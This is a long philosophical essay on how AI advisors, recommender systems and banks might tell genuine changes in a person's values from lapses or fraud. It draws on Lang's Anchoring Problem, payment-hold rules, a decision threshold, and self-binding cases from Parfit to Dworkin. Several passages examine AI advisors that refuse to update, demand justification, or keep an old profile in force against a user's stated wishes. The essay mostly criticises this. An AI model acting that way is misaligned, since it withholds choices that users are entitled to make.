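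Some bioethicists have proposed a program that would read an incapacitated patient's emails and social media posts and predict which treatment the patient would want. Villiger replies that such personal data can't support a prediction without a generalisation, such as "the more baby videos people watch, the more they will value parenthood". If the generalisation comes from other people, the prediction reflects those people's values. If it comes from the person's own past choices, it can't be about parenthood, because she has never been a parent.

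Every prediction requires a generalisation, and some predictions are still accurate, so this objection is weaker than it looks. Villiger considers this reply and answers that even accurate predictions would not settle the weight *w*. An AI could tell a woman exactly what she wants now and what she would want as a parent, but how much each should count is a question about values. He doubts that a "digital twin", a chatbot trained to imitate her as a parent, would make her future self less alien to her, since she could talk to a real parent who used to be like her.

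AI can still help her find testimony, estimate probabilities and reflect. But Villiger also reports a suggestion by the bioethicist Ben Schwan that a preference predictor might help to justify overruling patients who are able to decide for themselves, if their decision clearly conflicts with their more fundamental commitments. A predictor trained on data from the years before a transformative experience would find such conflicts most often in people whose fundamental commitments had changed.

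A profile can also fail when the options are familiar. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options may be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. Villiger's example is a choice between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher. On Chang's view, a person can settle the choice by committing to medicine, for instance, which gives them a new reason to prefer it. From then on, they behave like someone who had always preferred medicine. A system that learns from behaviour would wrongly infer that they had this preference before they chose.

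### Learning to love classical music

Daniel, who listened attentively to jazz until he came to love it, is an aspirant in Callard's sense. Aspirants work towards a value of which they have only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp". They act on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which are provisional reasons that point towards that value. A would-be wine connoisseur, for example, begins by sipping wines without knowing what she is supposed to notice.

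Suppose a man who has listened to hip-hop for twenty years decides to learn to love classical music. In the first month he starts ten symphonies and finishes two. On the bus home he plays hip-hop, and finishes nine tracks out of ten. A streaming service that ranks music by how likely he is to finish it will soon stop recommending symphonies, which removes the music he needs to change his taste. His listening history looks like that of someone who dislikes symphonies and occasionally plays one by accident. He knows he doesn't enjoy them yet, and is practising for that reason.

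He can't explain himself very well either. If someone asks why he keeps playing music that bores him, he may say that a friend loves it, or that there must be something in it. A better answer would describe what is good about the music, such as how Brahms transforms a theme, but he can't hear that until he has made some progress. On Callard's account, he can act rationally on the poor reason until then. A system that accepted only well-justified changes would reject his at the start, when his reasons are weakest.

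Having only vague reasons doesn't show that someone is an aspirant, though. A new member of a cult may also say that she will understand later. Progress is some evidence of aspiration. If the man finishes six symphonies out of ten by the summer, his early failures look like practice. But a cult can also teach its members to explain themselves more and more fluently, and in the first month the service has no progress to observe. It could instead let him say what he is trying to like, since it can't infer that from his skips.

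Callard thinks becoming a parent is usually less abrupt than Paul's argument suggests, because many people spend years thinking and learning about it first. Their profiles might contain early signs, such as questions to an assistant about childcare. These signs would suggest that someone wants to become a parent, but not what they will want once they are one.

### A right to change and a right to stay the same

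If nobody can know how a transformative choice will turn out, it is harder to justify stopping someone from making it. Akhlaghi considers three rules for when interference is permissible: when the experience would change the person for the worse, when interfering is in their best interests, and when the choice wouldn't maximise their expected utility. All three require knowledge that nobody has beforehand. The last two also leave open whether the interests of the present person or the future one should count.

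He proposes instead that people have a right to "revelatory autonomy", the right to decide for themselves whether to discover, through a transformative choice, how their lives will go and who they will become. He bases this right on the value of self-making, because people partly make themselves through such choices even when they can't foresee the result. Other people then have a duty not to interfere unless something outweighs the right, as when someone wants to go on a killing spree to find out what it is like.

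The right is stronger for choices that are more likely to change a person's core values. Akhlaghi thinks it takes much less to justify interfering with someone's choice to eat their first cheeseburger than with their choice to go to university. Eating a steak after ten years as a vegetarian may fall in between, since it could be a one-off meal or the start of a different way of life.

Akhlaghi counts even rational persuasion as interference. Arguing too early or too forcefully can deprive people of the chance to think for themselves, and it is disrespectful to argue as if you knew what the experience would be like for them. An assistant that tells a user "people like you usually regret having children" would be arguing as if it knew what having children would be like for her. It could still answer her question about the cost of childcare. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, where Akhlaghi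 worked, he accepts that giving factual information to someone who asks for advice can be permissible.

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, deny that this right exists. They argue that it can't apply to many transformative choices, that it would cover many choices unlikely to transform anyone, and that Akhlaghi's account requires as much unavailable knowledge as the rules he rejects. But they agree with him that interfering in transformative choices, even by argument, is justified much less often than people assume. A designer could accept that conclusion without settling whether the right exists.

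Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, accepts Akhlaghi's right and adds a right not to undergo transformative experiences. In one of his examples, seventeen-year-old Samuel has enough credits to skip his last year of high school. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by forcing him to start university early, even if it made him happier. His reason is that people have made themselves who they are through earlier choices and are entitled to affirm the result. But a bully may forfeit this right because his way of life violates other people's rights.

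The right in Silver's argument belongs to the person, who exercises it by choosing to stay as she is, so it doesn't justify a system that holds people to their old profiles. If a delivery app hides steak from a woman who has decided to eat meat, it preserves a self she has chosen to change. Silver's argument is a better objection to a feed that gradually changes her outlook without offering her the choice.

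## Whether a system may ask for reasons or delay

A system that can't tell whether someone has changed their mind can ask for an explanation, or wait while it finds out more, before following or refusing the apparent change. A recent proposal about AI advisors relies on asking, and financial regulators have written detailed rules about waiting.

### The Anchoring Problem

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, considers AI advisors that would help people live by their own values instead of values built into the advisor. The advisor would learn about its user from interviews, questionnaires and perhaps records of online behaviour. It would then build one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to become, and give advice that narrows the gap between them.

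Suppose the user is staying with a generous host who offers her a meat dish, and she asks the advisor whether to eat it. According to its models, she is a lapsed vegetarian who wants to return to the diet, so it reminds her of that. She replies that she doesn't recognise herself in this description. She is denying that she holds these ideals, rather than asking to set them aside for one evening.

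The advisor could "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values its user now professes, or "drop anchor" and keep to the values she started with. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between these the Anchoring Problem. If the advisor always chased the horizon, it would help people talk themselves out of anything hard, but always dropping anchor would mean treating every genuine change of mind as a lapse.

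Lang sees three possible explanations for the user's denial that she holds a value, assuming she and the advisor have understood each other. The models may have been wrong about her, she may have changed, or the models may be right and she denies it out of weakness of will or poor self-knowledge. Saying that she "never" held the value suggests an error in the models, and saying that she "no longer" holds it suggests a change, but people making excuses say the same things. The list also doesn't distinguish induced change from other kinds of change. The advisor would record an induced change as genuine because the user would truthfully say that she "no longer" holds the value.

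Lang's hardest case comes from the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu. A man believes in utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. After his advisor tells him to give away his spare wealth, he decides that the theory requires too much. He may have reasoned his way to a milder view, discovered that he never fully believed the strict one, or still believe the strict one but want to keep his money. A person can move from "I find this too hard" to "this theory requires too much" without noticing that they are different claims.

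### Weakness of will

Lang uses Callard's account of weakness of will to tell a lapse from a change of mind. Many conflicts between desires are only practical. Someone with one day in a town may not have time both to hike and to hear the orchestra, but wanting one doesn't count against wanting the other. In a lapse, the desires oppose each other directly. The vegetarian has a dominant perspective, which she endorses on reflection, and in which the taste of meat is no reason to eat it. She also has a subordinate perspective in which the taste is a good reason. She can't weigh the two against each other, because each excludes what the other counts as a reason. When she lapses, she acts on the subordinate perspective while still believing the dominant one.

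On this account, when the conflict is merely practical, an advisor can rule out weakness of will and help the user plan her day. When the conflict is direct, the advisor can ask how she feels. Feeling that she has betrayed herself suggests a lapse, while feeling that the old ideal has become foreign to her suggests a real change of mind. These clues are weak because, as in the survey of vegetarians, regret doesn't prove a lapse and its absence doesn't prove a change of mind.

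Lang would have the advisor support the dominant perspective by default. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is wrong and feels guilty about it, but he still lies to the men hunting for runaway slaves. An advisor that followed this default would urge Huck to hand Jim over, and would treat his guilt as evidence of weakness. Lang raises the case himself, crediting the philosopher Nomy Arpaly among others. He concludes that the user must be able to challenge the default, since a subordinate perspective may be a new value that the user doesn't yet understand. That is a fair reply, but Huck would find it hard to challenge the default, because he would have to argue for a view that he thinks is wicked.

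### Who can meet the burden of proof

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", a continuing conversation in which advisor and user owe each other reasons. The advisor might ask the utilitarian whether he used to believe the theory, what he felt when it suggested the donation, and whether earlier demands had also seemed too heavy until he met them. It must also be able to explain its own doubts. It asks for more justification when a change is abrupt, significant and "under-motivated" than when the change is minor and clearly explained.

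If people rarely reverse their values overnight, an overnight reversal needs more evidence than a gradual drift does. But "abrupt, significant and under-motivated" also describes many religious conversions. It fits aspiration too, since a person working towards a value can't yet say what is good about it.

Lang answers both points. The advisor should accept a radical change that has a radical justification, such as a transformative experience, so a new mother could give the birth of her baby as her reason. Aspirants need other people to think with, and co-reasoning gives them a partner. This works well for the man learning to love classical music if the questions help him listen, but badly if he has to answer them before the service will play him another symphony.

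Lang also says the user has to justify only the claim that her values have changed, not the new values themselves. "I spent a week on a farm and I don't feel the way I did" could be enough, even though it is a poor argument for eating meat. Lang admits that people explaining why they gave up an old value may well end up defending the one that replaced it.

Even the narrower burden favours people who are good at explaining themselves. Suppose articulate users give a convincing explanation for 90 percent of their genuine changes of mind and 60 percent of their lapses, while inarticulate users do so for 30 percent and 20 percent.

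| User | Genuine changes that an advisor requiring a convincing explanation would reject | Effect of a convincing explanation on the odds of genuine change | Effect of having none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulate | 10% | Multiplied by 1.5 | Divided by 4 |
| Inarticulate | 70% | Multiplied by 1.5 | Divided by 1.14 |

A missing explanation is evidence of an anomaly when the user usually explains herself well but almost none when she doesn't, much as a deep voice is no evidence of fraud when the customer always has one. An advisor would therefore need to know how well someone usually explains herself before drawing any conclusion from her silence. Lang leaves to future work the people whom the burden of proof would hurt most, those with little self-insight or little capacity for long discussions.

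### When refusing to update becomes a veto

According to Lang, co-reasoning holds the user to account without vetoing anything, because the advisor merely declines to revise its models until she has supported her claim. That is true of a system that only gives advice, since she can close the conversation and eat the meat. It is less true of an assistant that also orders her groceries, books her restaurants and filters her recipes, because it may keep choosing vegetarian food for her until she persuades it that she is no longer vegetarian.

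Lang recommends the same restraint when the evidence is indecisive or the user can't say why she feels differently. The advisor should then leave its models unchanged until it has more evidence. This isn't neutral, because it keeps the old profile in force. A better design would separate what the system records about the user from what it does for her. It could record that she was a vegetarian until March, that she says she now eats meat, and that nobody knows whether this will last, while still ordering her the steak.

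Part of the philosopher Matthieu Queloz's reply to Lang, *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), concerns unequal power. In any dispute about what the user values, the advisor can say "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions", and the user may find its perfect recall hard to resist even when the advisor is wrong. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), Lang accepts this description but argues that strong evidence should be hard to resist, whoever presents it. If 30 friends and relatives all remembered the same pattern, or if the user found it in her own journals, Lang says, she ought to take it seriously.

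But all 132 occasions came before she disavowed the value. The record would look the same whether or not she changed her mind this morning. A long, steady record does make a change less likely in advance, but, as with the first steak, it also makes a careless slip less likely. Friends are also better placed to judge than a system that has only the record, because one of them may have been at the farm. Lang concedes elsewhere that an advisor has no access to the life around its user and must rely on what she tells it. That seems to me the sounder principle, and it counts against treating the 132 occasions as decisive.

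An advisor can't be neutral about these disputes, because it needs some theory of how values change to judge them. Lang argues that users can't personalise that theory, because an advisor might then approve a revision to its own method of approving revisions, and so lose the authority it relied on to approve it. Lang therefore suggests that developers might disclose the theory, for instance by advertising a "Callardian" advisor, and agrees with Queloz that the public should be able to contest the norms such systems apply.

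### Holds on payments by verified customers

Banks face a similar problem with authorised push payment fraud, in which a customer who has proved her identity sends money because a fraudster has lied to her. Regulators in Britain and the United States therefore let firms hold some payments while the firms investigate.

British banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024 they have been able to take until the end of the fourth business day, under conditions set out in the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). In the United States, a rule from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, governs brokers. FINRA's *Attachment A* (2022) contains the current time limits. The rule protects "specified adults", whom Silver Law Group describes as people aged 65 or over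 and younger adults whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests.

| | UK payment delays | FINRA Rule 2165 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer | Reasonable belief that someone has exploited the customer financially, is doing so or will try to |
| Longest hold | End of the fourth business day after the order | 15 business days, plus 10 if an internal review supports the belief, plus 30 if the firm has also told a state authority or a court |
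| Notice | To the payer, with the reason, by the end of the next business day | To everyone authorised on the account and the customer's trusted contact, with the reason, within two business days |
| Must the firm hold? | No | No |

Both rules make exceptions to the duty to notify. A British bank should not alert a payer it comes to suspect of taking part in the fraud, and an American broker need not alert a relative it suspects of the exploitation.

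Neither rule lets a firm hold a payment just because it doesn't fit the customer's profile. The FCA states that an unusual payment "is not necessarily suspicious", since people with steady habits sometimes depart from them and others have good reasons for erratic habits. An unusual payment by itself justifies only further inquiry. The bank may delay it only if it has an objective basis for suspecting someone other than the customer of dishonesty. The British rule therefore doesn't cover a woman who decides to give her savings to a monastery without anyone deceiving her, however surprising the gift is.

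The American rule goes further in covering influence. Moore & Van Allen's *FINRA’s Expansion of Safeguards to Prevent the Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* quotes a definition of exploitation that includes gaining control of someone's money through "deception, intimidation or undue influence". A nephew who never lies to his aunt but wears her down until she wants to give him her shares could fit that definition. So the broker may have to judge whether someone has induced a client's preference, which is much harder than finding out whether an investment scheme exists.

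Under both rules, the burden of proof falls on the firm. It needs grounds before it acts, has to tell the customer what they are, and must end the delay when the time runs out unless it has another legal basis for refusing. In Lang's proposal, the user supplies the grounds, and the old profile can stay in force indefinitely. The FCA also expects a British bank to release the money as soon as it establishes that it should, without waiting for the fourth day. The bank must refund any interest and charges that the delay causes, even if it never sends the payment, but it doesn't have to compensate a customer who missed an investment. According to a government explanation of the regulations, carried by Better Regulation, the liability is partly meant to make banks use delays carefully.

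American holds may become much longer. FINRA's January 2026 draft would have raised the maximum from 55 business days to 145, about seven months, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Plans to Beef Up Fraud Rules* (2026). In August, FINRA asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve longer holds for specified adults and a new rule it calls a "speed bump", which would let firms delay transactions by customers of any age for up to 10 business days if they reasonably believe fraud is involved. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) reports that the first draft allowed five. The American Securities Association, an industry group, supported short delays but warned that long holds could lock older people out of their accounts, according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026).

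### Do the holds work?

The evidence is thin. Before the British rule took effect, the government forecast that fraud alerts would affect between 0.04 and 0.24 percent of payments, and that the power to delay would bring a net benefit of £87.7 million. RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a review by the committee that checks such forecasts, accepted the main business figures but rated the plan for monitoring the results weak. In June 2026 a member of parliament asked how often banks had used the power in 2025 and how much fraud it had interrupted. The Treasury minister Rachel Blake (2026) answered in *Payments* that her department does not collect these data. Banks should have some, because the FCA expects them to record why and for how long they delayed each payment, and whether they eventually completed it.

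Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of these scams fell by about 21 percent after October 2024, compared with 2023. That was also the month in which Britain began requiring banks to reimburse most victims, and the evaluation examined the reimbursement rule. Frontier Economics listed the delay legislation as out of scope, so nobody can read the 21 percent as the effect of delays. (Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported that losses rose by 19 percent in 2025, but those figures count scams when banks close the claim, which may be long after the payment.)

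In the United States, FINRA reviewed its protections for older investors and called them "helpful and effective". The review drew on feedback from interested parties, which can help show whether firms like having the power to place holds, but not how many exploited customers kept their money or how many holds stopped people from doing what they wanted.

The bank staff whom Frontier Economics interviewed explained how a pause might help. Specialist teams talk to the customer and try to get her to reassess the payment, which the industry calls "breaking the spell". Romance scams, in which a criminal pretends to be in love with the victim, show why this is needed. Victims make ten payments on average before they or their bank realise, according to Parallel Parliament's *APP Fraud report 2025* (2025). By the tenth, a payment to the same man fits her profile, so the repetition that helped the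 delivery app recognise a change of taste makes the fraud look like an established habit.

### A rule for following a change

How sure a system should be depends on what happens if it is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a change is genuine. Let *A* be the loss from wrongly accepting a change that isn't genuine, and *R* the loss from wrongly resisting one that is. Following the change has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*A*, and resisting it has an expected loss of *pR*. Following is better when

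$$(1-p)A < pR, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{A}{A+R}$$

Suppose that *R* is 4. If a music service wrongly accepts that a user no longer likes hip-hop, she skips a few songs, so *A* might be 1. The service should follow the change once *p* exceeds 1/5, or 20 percent. If a bank wrongly accepts that a customer wants to give away her savings, and the gift is irreversible, *A* might be 20, which raises the threshold to 20/24, or about 83 percent. In the earlier example, a customer's statement that she now ate meat raised the probability of a change from 1 percent to about 80 percent. That probability would be well above the music service's threshold but slightly below the bank's.

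The rule differs from Lang's burden of proof when a change is large but harmless to accept. Suppose a lifelong atheist tells her assistant that she has become a Christian and would like hymns in the morning. The change is abrupt and significant, and she can't explain it. But if the assistant wrongly accepts it, she only hears some unwanted hymns, so it should play them even if it thinks she is more likely to be joking or in a passing mood. If she asks it the same day to send her savings to a church, it should require much stronger evidence before making the transfer, but it should still play the hymns without proof of her faith.

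*R* can be high as well. For a dying woman who wants to see the church roof repaired, being wrongly refused may be as bad as being wrongly obeyed. With both losses at 20, the threshold falls to 0.5. A system can also lower *A* instead of demanding more proof. If the bank could recall the gift for a month and this cut *A* from 20 to 2, the threshold would drop to 0.33.

The losses must be the person's own, which usually differ from a company's. For the Spanish bank that Wedge and colleagues studied, a false alarm cost less than a hundredth as much as a missed fraud of the same size. That puts the threshold at 0.99, so the bank would block any purchase with more than about a 1 percent chance of fraud. Britain's reimbursement rule also moves much of *A* from customers to banks, up to £85,000 per claim, but most of *R*, including missed opportunities, stays with the customer. This gives banks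 a good reason to stop fraud, but also some reason to delay too many honest payments.

A designer can use the rule to decide how much certainty to require, but the rule can't make *p* reliable when the system estimates it from an old profile.

### When to ask and when to wait

Asking is worthwhile if the answer could change what the system does, and if it saves more than the question costs. Suppose for now that the person always gives a correct answer. Asking then removes the whole expected loss of the better option, so that loss is the most a question can be worth. With *R* still at 4:

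| Decision | Probability that the change is genuine | Expected loss if followed | Expected loss if resisted | Most that asking is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playlist (*A* = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Playlist (*A* = 1) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.8 | 0.05 |
| Gift of savings (*A* = 20) | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Gift of savings (*A* = 20) | 0.95 | 1 | 3.8 | 1 |

If an interruption counts as a loss of 0.2 for the user, the music service should ask when a change of mind and an anomaly are equally likely, but play the new music without asking when a change of mind is 95 percent likely. The bank should ask in both cases.

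However, people who have been deceived often give wrong answers. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the gift is genuine. It asks "Are you sure?", and 95 percent of genuine givers say yes, but so do 80 percent of victims, because the fraudster has coached them. A yes raises the probability that the gift is genuine to only 54 percent, well below the 83 percent the bank needs to release the payment. The bank would hold the payment whatever the answer, so asking doesn't help it decide.

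Now suppose that the bank pauses the payment and a specialist explains to her how this kind of scam works, after which only 5 percent of victims still say yes. If she says yes, the probability that she is a genuine giver rises to 95 percent, and the bank can send the money. The expected loss falls from 2 to 0.6. Even if the pause causes each genuine giver a loss of 0.5, which adds 0.25 on average, pausing is still much better than refusing. But if a longer hold raised that loss to 3, it would add 1.5, and the bank would do slightly better to refuse at once. A delay is useful as long as someone is learning something from it, but after that it amounts to an unacknowledged refusal.

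*Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, from Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), makes the general point that slowing payments gives people time to think but imposes costs when the payments are legitimate. In a survey for PSR (2025), British consumers said they would accept slightly slower payments for safety. This gives some support for a pause of a few days, but not for one of seven months.

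### Having to justify oneself

A critic could accept all these numbers and still object to the questions. When a woman tells her delivery app that she now eats meat and it asks her why, answering may take her four seconds, and she may even enjoy it. But if she gets the steak only when the app finds her answer convincing, she has to justify a choice that she has the authority to make. On this view, it is wrong to make getting what she wants depend on someone else's approval of her reasons, even if the app accepts them.

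A designer might try to account for this wrong by raising the penalty for asking from 0.2 to, say, 1. The critic would reply that this misunderstands the complaint. If the wrong were just another penalty, a large enough expected benefit would always outweigh it, and a system could then cross-examine people about their religion or their marriage. Akhlaghi's argument that even rational persuasion can interfere with someone's self-making gives the critic some support.

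The objection is strong against demands for reasons, but much weaker against questions that don't require the user to defend what she values. A system that asks "Did you mean to order the steak?" is checking for a slip, and a plain yes settles it. A bank that asks a customer "Have you met this man in person?" is asking about the man, and it has to tell her why it suspects him, which may be something she would want to know before she pays.

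It also matters whether the user asked for the scrutiny. Lang has in mind a product that people choose because they want help living up to their aspirations. Someone who hires a coach has little reason to complain when the coach asks why she skipped training, and she can still dismiss the coach. A delivery app, a bank or a music service has no such invitation and would need one before asking about a user's reasons.

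## Earlier wishes that are meant to bind later ones

People sometimes ask in advance for their later wishes to be questioned, or even refused. A gambler who has lost his savings may tell every betting site to turn him away, however much he later wants to play. An instruction like this, to resist certain later wishes of one's own, is called self-binding. Refusing the gambler's bet could then be a way of respecting him, unless he has since changed his mind.

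### Five minutes on social media

In Pettigrew's example of temptation, he can spend five minutes on social media, thirty minutes or none, and he ranks these options as follows:

| Time | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00, before logging on | Five minutes | None | Thirty minutes |
| 1:05, while logged on | Thirty minutes | Five minutes | None |
| 1:31, after logging off | Five minutes | None | Thirty minutes |

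If he does what he most prefers at each moment, he logs on at one o'clock, stays on at 1:05, and gets the outcome that he ranks last both before and after. If he foresees this, he can stay offline, but that is only his second choice. He can instead bind himself by installing an app at 12:59 that will log him off after five minutes. This gets him his first choice minus the cost of the app, so it is worthwhile if he prefers five minutes online with the app to staying offline.

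Binding seems right here largely because the wish it overrides is so brief. By 1:31 he agrees with his earlier self again, and if he doesn't, he can delete the app. Pettigrew observes that people side with the earlier preferences more readily in such cases than when a change is lasting and comes from something profound, such as adopting a child. Pettigrew's objection that a plan made at twenty shouldn't rule a whole life would count against an app that nobody could uninstall, but hardly against this one. The app will still have false alarms. If a friend in trouble writes to him at 1:04, he has a good reason to stay online that he couldn't have foreseen at 12:59, but the app will log him off anyway.

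### The Russian and his wife

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give it away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as merely his "later self". In middle age he does lose them, and he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

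The case for refusing him depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Parfit explores the view that this depends on psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, which can be stronger or weaker. A great change of conviction may then resemble the end of one self and the start of another. The wife made her promise to a young man who, in this sense, no longer exists, so nobody can release her from it. Parfit compares it to a promise to help a friend's children, made to the friend before he died.

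He contrasts the Russian with a smoker who makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. You can justify refusing the smoker without appealing to later selves, because addiction clouds his judgement. But the Russian is of sound mind, and most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise made to him.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses the idea of successive selves against the young man. If the landowner is a different self, the young man has signed away somebody else's inheritance. This seems to me to free the wife from her promise, because if her husband is the same man, he can release her, and if he isn't, the land was never the young man's to give. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed the wife too, so if a promise can bind only the self who makes it, as Parfit finds plausible, hers may no longer bind her. Her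 husband also keeps many of his memories and traits, and perhaps with them some of his right to release her.

A digital assistant with the same instruction would have even less reason to refuse him. The wife may feel that she would be betraying the man she married, but the assistant has no history with that man, and it now serves the landowner. It could also store the exact words of the promise for fifty years, so its commitment wouldn't fade with time. The Russian's instruction applies whenever he changes his mind, whatever the reason, so an assistant that followed it would have to treat even a thoughtful explanation of the change as grounds for refusing him.

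### Treatment that patients request in advance

In a psychiatric self-binding directive, a person with a severe episodic illness instructs clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey about such directives. Bipolar disorder involves episodes of mania or depression, usually with periods of recovery between them. The charity Bipolar UK emailed the survey to its mailing list in 2017, and 932 people who reported the diagnosis completed it. Of these, 77 percent thought it was definitely or probably a good idea for their care plan to apply even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode, 13 percent were neutral and 10 percent were against.

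The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave. Many people gave more than one.

| Theme | Supporters (463) | Undecided (37) | Opponents (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Thinking during illness can be valid | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as faster treatment | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Problems with writing or applying a directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |
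| Threats to rights, autonomy or self-respect | Under 1% | 19% | 40% |

One supporter already had such an arrangement and wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Another was convinced during episodes that they truly wanted to die, and described being extraordinarily grateful afterward that they had not died by suicide. One opponent enjoyed being manic, got a lot done, and doubted that any psychiatrist would agree to leave mania out of the plan. Another feared changing their mind while well and forgetting to update the document.

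The sample probably exaggerates the support. Fewer than 6 percent of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and those interested in planning their care were more likely to do so. The question also opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. But many supporters knew compulsory treatment firsthand, since 36 percent of them had been detained under mental health law, compared with 25 percent of opponents. An earlier analysis of the same survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, linked interest in self-binding to both experience of compulsory treatment and trust in mental health services.

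The United Nations committee on disability rights rejects the notion of impaired decision-making capacity and wants to abolish involuntary treatment. Gergel and colleagues reply that many people with bipolar disorder want to use directives to exercise their autonomy, because they know an episode will temporarily take it away. That is a good answer for people who want a directive, but it doesn't support imposing treatment on those who don't.

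The survey asked about opinions, so it can't show whether directives improve care, but it does show when people would want others to overrule them. Most respondents, whether for or against directives, seemed to assume that one would take effect only once illness had impaired their ability to decide. That condition makes a directive much easier to defend than the Russian's document. Episodes also end, so the person can then compare the directive with what happened and rewrite or withdraw it.

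### Gamblers who ban themselves

GAMSTOP is a free service that lets people in the UK block themselves from all licensed gambling websites and apps. They choose a minimum period of six months, one year or five years, and can't lift the block before that period ends, even if they change their minds. Afterwards the block stays in place for another seven years unless they ask to have it removed, according to GAMSTOP's *Can I self exclude for more than five years*.

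Since December 2024, people have also been able to choose five years with automatic renewal. Under GAMSTOP's *Terms of Use*, the block can renew four times, for a total of 25 years. Users can turn renewal off only in the last six months of each five-year period, and someone who misses that window must wait four and a half years for the next one.

Gamblers disagree about how long a ban should last. In *‘We are not the ones to blame’*, German interviewees thought that a temporary ban was too short for people with a gambling disorder, but that an irreversible permanent one would deter people from signing up. One man, Carl, wanted an unlimited ban that he could later reverse. Another, Rainer, said that in the phases when he wanted to stop he was "always very radical" and might have banned himself for life. His remark is a warning about self-binding in general, because a man who asks for a ban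 just after losing his wages may be in as unusual a state as he was when he placed the bet.

The evidence on the effects of self-exclusion is encouraging but weak. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a review, describes a study in which symptoms of problem gambling had fallen after six months, though by less among the fifth of participants who had tried to get round their ban. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, since people tend to sign up when things are at their worst. In another programme, for gambling venues, about a third of participants gambled at a venue from which they had banned themselves. The others stayed away mainly because they feared embarrassment, a deterrent that websites lack.

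Sweden's national self-exclusion register covers both online and land-based gambling, but *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* notes that people can use illegal or foreign operators instead. Users interviewed for *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* still reported major advantages. Some had signed up partly to prove to people close to them that they were willing to quit. Interviewees also wanted clearer obstacles to gambling again once a ban ended.

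Unlike a psychiatric directive, a gambling ban applies without anyone judging whether the person can still decide for himself. It therefore also stops a man who has calmly concluded that he can enjoy a small bet on the Grand National. This seems acceptable because he gives up so little, and only for a period he chose. A video feed could offer a similar ban on betting clips. In the TikTok audit, these clips sometimes returned once an account began watching them again.

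### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) argues that a directive about dementia should bind even if the person who made it will never again be able to reconsider it. (He is not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote about second-order desires.) One reason to respect people's choices is that they usually know their own interests best. Dworkin accepts that this gives little support to choices about circumstances they have never experienced. But he thinks autonomy also matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values. Someone who cares about the shape of her whole life will care how it ends, so he concludes that her right to autonomy includes "precedent autonomy", the right to decide in advance how others will treat her if she loses the capacity to run her own life.

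He tests this with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who signed a refusal of blood transfusions but asks for one when he needs it to survive.

| Patient who asks for treatment | Able to decide now? | Would object later? | What autonomy requires, for Dworkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness who finds that he wants to live, but will be appalled tomorrow | Yes | Yes | Treat him |
| Witness whom the accident has deranged, but who will recover | No | Yes | Withhold the transfusion |
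| Person with permanent dementia who earlier refused treatment | No | No | Withhold the treatment |

Dworkin infers from the first two cases that the patient's capacity to decide is what matters, since both men would object later and only one gets the transfusion. He applies the same principle to dementia and admits that the result is austere. He says that people may be unable to refuse someone who pleads for life, and may have good reasons to give in, but that they would violate that person's autonomy by giving in.

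The inference has a gap, because in both cases the man will later be appalled by the transfusion. The cases show that capacity matters when someone will return to his old values, but not whether it matters when he won't. A person with bipolar disorder, like the second Witness, can expect to recover and judge what the doctors did, but a person with advanced dementia can't.

Much of the later debate concerns a real woman called Margo, whose case Carter (2022) recounts in *Advance Directives*. Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease, painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in what looked like random order. The medical student who met her thought her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known. In a later book, Dworkin asks readers to imagine that she had once signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. He would follow the directive, and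 says that this would even be in her best interests. He distinguishes people's experiential interests in things they enjoy, such as painting, from their critical interests in what makes their lives as a whole go well. He thinks that Margo can no longer form a view about her critical interests, so the view she recorded in the directive still applies.

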